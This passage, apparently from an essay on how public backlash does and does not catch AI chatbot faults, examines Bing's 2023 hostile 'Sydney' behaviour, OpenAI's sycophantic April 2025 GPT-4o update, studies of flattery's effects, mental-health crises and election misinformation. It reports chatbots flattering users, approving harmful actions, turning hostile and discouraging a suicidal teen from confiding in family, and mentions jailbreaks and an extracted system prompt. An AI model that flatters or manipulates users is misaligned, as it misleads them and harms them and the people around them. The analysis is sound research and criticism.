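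The India tests also seem to have skipped a safety review that was supposed to come first. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which found that Microsoft tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model that later powered the new Bing, in India in 2022 without clearance from its joint safety board with OpenAI and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. In a separate policy statement, Microsoft says that the joint board did review GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the Indian test or covered a different release. It isn't clear which model Gupta was talking to, or whether the board would have noticed the fault.

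### What the laboratory was looking for

Microsoft had tested the model quite a lot. In its April 2023 account of the new Bing, Microsoft says red teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, began in the late summer of 2022. It put the finished Bing through further rounds before the preview. Other testers looked for shortcomings in its features.

These testers may have missed the fault because they were looking for other kinds of problems. Microsoft lists the problematic content that its filters and instructions were meant to reduce, such as violence, self-harm, hateful speech and text about illegal activities. Its measurements focused on harmful content, false or unsupported statements, and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Roose's conversation fits this explanation. The filter removed the message about viruses and nuclear codes, a category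 Microsoft had prepared for, but let through an hour of unwanted declarations of love.

By April, Microsoft could also test whole conversations without the public. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and a second chatbot played the user in conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labeled the results, using guidelines that staff refined until its labels largely matched those of human reviewers. A developer could let such a simulated user talk for 50 turns, or have it insist politely that the year is 2023. But the developer would first have to decide to look for behavior like sulking, and before February that may have been harder than running the test.

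Paid testers might not have needed such tools, since Roose found the fault in one evening. Microsoft still preferred to learn from release. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes what Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that month: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." That's true, but the Center wanted companies to test their products fully in the laboratory before release, not to perfect them. Even modest testing would seem to include a couple of hours of small talk.

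The public alarm came before Microsoft opened Bing to everyone, and in that sense the preview worked. But the alarm came too late to protect the preview's testers or Gupta.

### Why Bing behaved this way

Nobody outside the two companies can say for certain, and in February the people inside didn't seem sure either. Scott told Roose he didn't know why Bing had confessed its love.

Microsoft's first-week review offered two explanations. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person talking to it. Both are plausible given how a language model works. Bing passes the recent conversation to the model, and once that contains several paragraphs of quarreling or courtship, more of the same becomes a likely continuation. Scott said that the further a user teases the model down a "hallucinatory path", the further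 it gets from reality. This would also explain the rake exchange, since Bing could still answer an ordinary question but the conversation it was working from included an hour of love talk.

A later fix gives some support to the idea that the model confused different sources of text. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported that Microsoft had begun tagging text to help the model distinguish between what the user had typed, what came from search results and what it had written itself. Microsoft would have had little reason to do this if the model had always told them apart.

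The evidence for mirroring is more mixed. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta grew more aggressive as he became frustrated, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. That could well have made its replies worse. But by his account the chatbot first became rude when he compared it to another robot, before he threatened to report it. Roose was friendly and told Bing he liked its honesty, which might have encouraged some warmth but doesn't explain why Bing carried on after he had turned it down. Mirroring seems to explain how these conversations escalated better than it explains how they started.

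Neither explanation accounts for why Bing seemed so much worse than ChatGPT, which people could also talk to at length. The difference may lie in training, as Evan Hubinger suspected. Bing ran on GPT-4, a newer model than the one behind ChatGPT at the time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training. Outside accounts conflict on whether Microsoft's version had gone through reinforcement learning based on people's ratings, the stage that had done much to make ChatGPT polite. If it hadn't, that could explain much of the difference. But this is conjecture, and so is Roose's guess that the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human.

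### What the caps changed

Microsoft could impose the five-turn cap without settling any of this. By its own figures, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, so it could expect the cap to inconvenience only a minority.

Microsoft also closed off some subjects. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that Bing had stopped discussing itself, a change that Reddit users were among the first to notice. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* described how a Bloomberg reporter ran into the restriction by accident. The reporter thanked Bing for being cheerful, and Bing suggested follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When the reporter clicked on that question, Bing replied that it preferred not to continue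 the conversation. The reporter asked whether this had been the wrong thing to say and got several blank responses.

Bing therefore still suggested a subject it would no longer discuss. This is roughly what we would expect if Microsoft had put restrictions around the model to keep people from encountering Sydney, without changing what the model tended to write.

The restrictions also annoyed users. *Microsoft Bing Chat update* (2023) reports that testers at Windows Latest found the chatbot "very dumbed down" and complained that it could no longer make questionnaires. An Ars Technica article, excerpted in Jerz's *Microsoft limits long conversations to address "concerns being raised"*, reported that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Bing and that its fans weren't happy. Their complaint was reasonable, because someone who wanted help with a long piece of writing had done nothing to provoke Sydney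 and now had to start again after every fifth question.

Microsoft gave way to objections to its chat limits almost as quickly as it had to the original alarm. On February 21, it raised the session limit to six turns and allowed 60 turns a day. It raised the daily limit to 100 on February 24 and the session limit to eight soon after. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* reported that on March 8 Mehdi announced limits of ten turns a session and 120 a day, saying that steady progress on quality had given the company the confidence to expand.

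Some of that progress was in how the chatbot behaved. Besides the tagging, Microsoft let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones. It also said it had improved behaviors that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial", without explaining how. These later changes may have fixed more of the fault than the caps did, but Microsoft did not report how often hostile replies occurred before and after them.

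A small incident that spring suggests that some of the old tendency remained. OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its ‘rude personality’ even with restrictions* (2023) reported on May 1 that Bing gave a Reddit user instructions for a game controller and signed off with "I hope this helps, suckers". Bing then deleted the comment, apologized and suggested a different topic. A single anecdote can't show how common this was, but it looks like another case of a filter removing a reply after the model had written it.

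## The GPT-4o update: did the public see what company tests missed?

In February 2023 Microsoft had no test for a sulking chatbot and no public rule against one. OpenAI was better prepared when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, with a written rule against flattery, a team to judge ChatGPT's tone, and a trial on real users. If the public still noticed something OpenAI had missed, that would be good evidence that some faults only show up in real use.

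OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, a short one just after the rollback and a longer one on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed it for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The accounts mostly agree, but they differ on how clearly the staff had recognized the problem before release.

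### How OpenAI chose the update

Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted to improve the model's science, coding and what the Times calls "fuzzier traits", such as intuition. OpenAI then shortlisted the handful that scored highest on its tests of intelligence and safety.

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but not sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

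The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, and how it answered on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI measured some other misbehavior, such as deception, mainly to track its progress over time. Flattery didn't fit neatly into either set of tests. A user who asks about a business plan isn't malicious, and a chatbot that calls the plan brilliant hasn't given out dangerous instructions. OpenAI reserves its heaviest testing for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and it expected this update to be "fairly subtle".

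OpenAI then ran an A/B test of the finalists, looking at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, which the company came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI gave that second result a lot of weight. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had pushed the company to track usage since early 2023, despite colleagues who didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. A company spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI watches this figure because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But people also come back to be flattered, and the return rate doesn't separate flattery from usefulness.

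OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before without knowing exactly what users were responding to. In its *Model Release Notes* for an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version. It added that it would like to say how the responses differed, but was still researching how to measure that.

In the last check before each launch, experienced model designers talk to the new model to see whether it seems helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and that its praise of users was over the top. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

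OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true. Perhaps nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, but the Model Behavior team recognized it anyway and discussed it internally. Still, a team that has identified the fault by name gives a much stronger warning than a colleague who finds the model slightly odd, so OpenAI's version makes its decision to go ahead look more reasonable.

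Neither account identifies who made that decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists this as an open question, along with how HH scored on OpenAI's internal measures and what score it needed. More may become public, since eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that in June 2026 a group of states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged.

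### The weekend

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". He also conceded that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) puts his acknowledgment of the problem on Friday, so he was agreeing with the critics about a day after the release began.

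Users spent the weekend looking for something the model wouldn't praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* collects several more examples. One person claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley into three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT reassured them that this wasn't "wrong". When another told the model that it had become too sycophantic, it replied that noticing this put the user "at a higher level of self-awareness than most". Some replies were alarming, such as those that encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

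On Sunday night Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (VentureBeat, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) compared the old and new wording, which a user had extracted from the model. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

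Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on Monday that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the message's line about the user's vibe hadn't caused the problem, and other observers pointed out that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, by then a former Microsoft executive, argued that instructions can't just switch off sycophancy that a model learned in training.

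The teams that work on ChatGPT met on Monday in what the Times describes as an impromptu war room, and OpenAI began the rollback the same day. It restored the earlier version for free users overnight and for paying users on Tuesday. Outsiders had needed about two days to show that the flattery was real and easy to reproduce. They could do much less to find its cause, which lay in training data and reward signals that only OpenAI could see.

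### How a thumbs-up could tip the balance

OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when its engineers tested them separately. The engineers had tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

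OpenAI hasn't published the weights, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a mediocre short story. The model can give an honest reply or a flattering one, and two signals score each reply between 0 and 1.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w, or 0.8 − 0.4w. The flattering reply scores 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, or 0.6 + 0.3w. The scores are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, so the flattering reply scores higher when w exceeds about 0.29. At a weight of 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.72 to 0.66. At 0.4, it trails by 0.64 to 0.72, even though the main signal still gives it 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.6.

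The same arithmetic shows how two changes can do damage together even if an engineer who tested each one alone would have found nothing wrong. With the thumbs signal weighted at 0.2, the honest reply wins. Now suppose that better memory lets the model add personal details to its flattery, and that the main signal wrongly scores these details as helpfulness, raising the flattering reply from 0.6 to 0.7. Without the thumbs signal, the honest reply would still win, 0.8 to 0.7. With the thumbs signal at the same 0.2 weight, the flattering reply wins, 0.74 to 0.72.

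How much would such small margins affect what the chatbot writes? *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a standard idealized model of this kind of training. In that model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the training pushes toward reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

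Suppose the model flattered 10% of the time beforehand and β is 50 (also an invented figure). With a weight of 0.2 on thumbs, flattery falls to about 0.6% of replies. With a weight of 0.4, it rises to about 86%. In both cases, the two replies' rewards differ by less than a tenth of a point. Real training is messier, but the example shows how a company could make a change it considered subtle and end up with a model whose personality is noticeably different.

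Shapira and colleagues also prove that weak training pressure makes a model more sycophantic if replies that agree with a user's false belief earn more reward on average than replies that correct it. Reward signals of this kind come from human choices, so a bias in people's preferences can become a bias in the reward. These differences in reward were common in the paper's experiments, and they changed the models' behavior in every setup tested.

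All this assumes that people reward flattery, and the evidence for that is weaker than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the answer they like better, the more agreeable answer won in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 percentage points there, 10.6 in a collection from Anthropic, and only 1.5 in one that sampled people in five countries to study their values. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

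If the preference for flattery in the invented example were weak, with the thumbs signal giving the flattering reply 0.6 and the honest one 0.5, flattery would win only when thumbs made up more than two-thirds of the total reward. So either OpenAI gave user approval a lot of weight, or its users liked flattery more than the average person in these collections did.

Both have some support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges that users liked. The difference also varies a lot around its average. When Chatbot Arena users had made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a difference of 23.4 points in favor of the more agreeable answer. On the same kind of claim, people in the five-country collection slightly preferred less agreement. People picking the answer they like, as in OpenAI's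 A/B test, may judge differently from people asked to think about values.

Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that putting a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This makes OpenAI's suspicion more plausible, though it doesn't show what happened inside HH.

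### Why trial users liked what others mocked

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn a thumbs-up and then counted, among other things, how often it got one. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether getting more approval was a good idea.

People can also enjoy one compliment but tire of constant flattery. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it, since the backlash came within a day or two of the release.

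The ability to compare notes may have mattered more. Someone in an A/B test sees only the praise they receive, which may well seem deserved. Once people post their conversations, they can see that the model praises everybody. The software engineer Sean Goedecke mentions that if you asked GPT-4o to guess your IQ, it would always answer 130 or 135. By comparing answers, users could tell that the number meant nothing.

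In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, Goedecke himself doubted that the critics spoke for most users. He notes that developers on Twitter aren't typical ChatGPT users, and thinks it at least plausible that the average user loved the validation. Nothing OpenAI has published rules this out, and the A/B result supports it a little. The company withdrew HH because the most vocal users hated it and it fell short of OpenAI's own expectations, and neither reason requires that most people disliked it.

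This objection would be serious if the standard were popularity, but HH broke the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy no matter how many people enjoyed it. In effect, the users who complained were enforcing OpenAI's own policy, though most probably objected simply because the praise was ridiculous.

OpenAI could have tested for compliance with part of this rule before the release. The Spec requires the factual content of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, which a tester can check by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and some AI experts told the Times they were astounded that OpenAI didn't have one. Still, a test of factual answers could easily have missed the problem with HH. A model can give the correct date of a battle when the user has it wrong and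 still overpraise an idea for a cereal cafe, so OpenAI would also have needed to test how the model responds to people's ideas and work.

Georgetown Law's brief notes that OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that month. The cut may have been unwise, but it explains little about HH. More time on the existing tests wouldn't have revealed flattery that none of them measured, and the staff who talked to the model noticed it anyway.

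### What the staff knew and what the public added

Members of OpenAI's staff disliked HH's flattery before the release, so the episode is weak support for the claim that only real use could have revealed it. People who knew the Model Spec well noticed it within a few hours of talking with the model. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over those people's judgment.

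That is easier to see afterwards. Whether the decision was foolish at the time depends partly on how often the same testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI hasn't said. If they complained about every new version, a manager could reasonably have discounted their doubts, but if they rarely complained, the company ignored a strong signal.

The public did add evidence. Testers who sense that something is off have trouble arguing against a chart showing that users prefer the new version, especially when they can't say how often the problem occurs. By Sunday OpenAI had many examples from the public, including some bizarre ones that its staff may never have thought to try. Embarrassment presumably also pushed OpenAI to act. Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly."

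But a company doesn't always need an outcry to reverse a release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. According to the release notes, automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI could act on that increase because it was already tracking flags. In April it wasn't measuring flattery, and the only people inside the company who had noticed it had been overruled.

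### The version OpenAI restored

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the version OpenAI restored as one from November 2024, which appears to be a mistake. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-4o on January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025, and according to the April 29 entry, the company had reverted "the most recent update". Undoing only the April update would bring back the March version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as the March one, known internally as GG. The confusion may come from OpenAI's model names for outside developers. When OpenAI released the March version, it had not yet given developers a dated copy, so anyone looking for the previous dated model could have found November's instead.

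The difference matters because GG was also sycophantic. In his Sunday post, also reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025), Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, and GG was the update before HH. Users had been complaining about GG for weeks. eWeek described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes in which people found ChatGPT relentlessly cheerful and unwilling to push back on even their worst ideas. OpenAI left GG in place until it released HH, which was worse, and then restored GG as the fix.

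According to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding. Some users would have minded losing those abilities. But the people protesting about HH had no say in that choice, and OpenAI's announcement described the restored version only as having "more balanced behavior".

GG also casts doubt on how much the thumbs signal explains. If OpenAI first added it for HH, something else must have made GG sycophantic. One candidate is earlier training on user feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The thumbs signal may have made an already sycophantic model more so. In that case, the rollback removed only the added sycophancy.

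People seem to have protested because the change was so large. HH was so much more flattering than GG that they noticed within hours and made fun of it, while GG had drawn plenty of complaints without forcing OpenAI to act. This worried Goedecke. He thought people had turned on HH because it was bad at flattery, at least with engineers who knew how such models behave, and that a smoother version might have drawn no complaints.

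## Harms the public does not protest

A backlash starts when people notice what a chatbot is doing and dislike it. A chatbot can therefore do a lot of harm without causing a backlash if its users enjoy the harmful behavior or cannot see it.

### Flattery that people like

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how readily models approve of the user's actions, views and self-image. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Approval of the user is a less obvious kind of flattery, and a model can give it even while disagreeing with them. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it has both contradicted and flattered them.

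The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. Another model then judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The first set was 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51%. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47%.

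Cheng and colleagues say in summary that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure looks like the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap of 49 percentage points rather than a 49% relative increase.

The Decoder describes one exchange in which somebody asked whether it had been wrong to hang their trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The top answer on Reddit said the lack of cans meant visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of cans "unfortunate". Hardly anyone would post that reply online as an outrage, because it is polite and sounds fairly sensible. You would have to read many such replies to notice that the models sided with about half of the people whom other readers had blamed.

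Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people and registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum. They read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model set up either to take their side or not. Everyone then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

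| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

Among people who had used the less flattering model, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had used the flattering one.

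Participants also preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

All the participants in the experiments lived in the United States, and the researchers measured what people said they would do after one short exchange. They didn't find out who went on to apologize, or whether anyone still felt the same a week later.

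The study also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval, so the results can't separate the effect of taking someone's side from the effect of telling them off. In the third experiment, the one most like real use, some participants may well have been in the right, and becoming more confident would not have harmed them.

Still, the drop in willingness to make amends in that experiment was about half a point on a seven-point scale, a fair amount for one short conversation. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, it could affect many friendships.

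Few of those conversations would lead to a complaint. The user is satisfied, and the friend who never gets an apology probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. This complicates the argument that adults should be free to choose a flattering chatbot. They may be entitled to take that risk for themselves, but part of the harm falls on people who had no say in the choice.

In the first experiment, a warm, chatty reply and a flat, machine-like one had about the same effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Much of the mockery of HH, the April update to GPT-4o, was about its gushing style. A developer could end that mockery by removing the gushing, without changing the effect on people's judgment.

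### Crises after the rollback

Some conversations had much higher stakes than a missed apology. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. These emails weren't complaints. Altman asked a few of his lieutenants to look into them.

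Similar conversations continued through the spring and summer, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH and restored GG, the earlier, less sycophantic model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The Times counted almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Of these, nine went to the hospital and three died.

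These findings describe what happened during the conversations and don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. Some of these people might have become ill anyway. The total includes only the cases that reporters found, so the true number is presumably higher.

The best-known case is Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. According to the Times, the chatbot occasionally suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August. The chatbot's messages are on record, but OpenAI's legal responsibility for his death is an allegation.

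At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company had no count of its own to compare with the lack of complaints.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

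These numbers count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause, and some people in any population of 800 million will be in crisis in any given week. The signs are also rare enough that even a low rate of false alarms would greatly inflate the count. OpenAI's detector flagged seven users in every 10,000, and if it wrongly flagged just one in 2,000, five of those seven would be false alarms. OpenAI also took its sample after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, so the estimates can't show how common such conversations were in the spring.

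Estimates that rely on detecting signs of psychosis could also understate the risk. Mental health professionals told the Times that the people most vulnerable to constant validation include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Many of them might be affected without ever showing signs that a detector would recognize.

When OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations related to mental health, it found large faults that the public hadn't protested. The previous version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of these conversations, compared with 92% for an updated version. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the earlier version wasn't failing this often in everyday use. Users had been protesting about GPT-5 since August, but their complaint was that it seemed cold.

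### Seven people in 10,000

If a company tested an update on 10,000 users, about seven of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, at OpenAI's rate of 0.07%.

Suppose (with invented figures) that the update raises the share of users who come back each day from 50% to 51%, but is so bad for those seven that they all stop using the chatbot. If 51% of the other 9,993 users return, that is 50.96% of the full 10,000, so the update still looks like a success to the company. In reality, the seven might return more often than anyone else and so count in the update's favor, since some of the people in the Times' account used ChatGPT for many hours a day.

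The company could count the crises directly, but a trial of this size would still be too small. With 10,000 people in each group, seven might show signs of psychosis or mania with the old version and 14 with the new one. Even if the two versions were equally safe, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, the company would need roughly 34,000 people in each group.

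That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI could easily have run a large enough trial. It would have had to decide beforehand to count crises.

Academic studies rarely have samples of that size. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. At a rate of 0.07%, the expected number of participants showing signs of psychosis or mania in a given week would be less than one.

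The team studied more common problems. It randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, it measured how lonely they were, how much they socialized, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot, and whether they used it compulsively.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, though they also socialized less. But those who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it than those who used it less, even after the researchers controlled for their initial loneliness and dependence. A company that looked only at the average change in loneliness would have been reassured.

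The study doesn't show that heavy use made anyone lonely, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. People whose lives were getting worse during the month may have turned to the chatbot more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the average improvement might have come from something else, such as the holidays. Participants talked to ChatGPT for only 5.32 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the study provides very little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all day.

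The paper, dated March 25, 2025, reported that heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. Four of its authors worked at OpenAI. A month later the company released HH, partly because it brought users back more often. The paper's finding was at least a reason not to treat more frequent use as good news.

Asking users about their own experience might not help much either. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, yet slightly over half described their chatbots in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". In the transcripts that 244 of them donated, more than 80% of the sessions focused on emotional and social support.

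In this study too, heavier use seemed to go with higher well-being overall. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it went with lower well-being, most strongly when they used chatbots for companionship. This is again a correlation, and lonely people may simply seek out chatbots. Either way, the overall result obscured the users who were doing worst.

### Errors and patterns that no single user can see

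People who ask a chatbot for the voter registration deadline usually don't know it, so they wouldn't know to object if the answer were wrong.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers for a nonprofit put common questions from voters to seven AI chatbots and search tools. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that, in a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, trying to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

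Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. In an example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

The companies dispute some of this. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on Claude's website.

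Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported on a separate study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place.

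Some people in Missouri would have spotted that error. A wrong deadline is much harder to catch, because the right one depends on where the voter lives. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that voting rules vary between states, counties and precincts, and change with every election cycle. Someone who misses a deadline may eventually find out that the chatbot was wrong, but they could just as easily blame the election office or their own memory. Even if they do blame the chatbot, one complaint about one date is unlikely to start a backlash.

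Other faults show up only when someone compares many conversations. From September, the nonprofit's researchers asked four of their questions in Spanish as well as English, in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% in English. A Spanish speaker who is refused an answer can't tell that an English speaker would have been more likely to get one.

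Asking the question once in each language wouldn't settle it, since the English version also fails about one time in seven. Someone would need to ask about 80 questions in each language to have a good chance of detecting a gap this large.

Members of the public sometimes run such tests, as they did with Twitter's image cropping and GPT-4o's IQ guesses. But in those cases somebody already suspected a particular fault that anyone could check in a minute, and the results were funny enough to post. A higher refusal rate for Spanish questions about voting is neither quick to check nor funny, and it took a funded research project to find it.

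### Conduct inside the company

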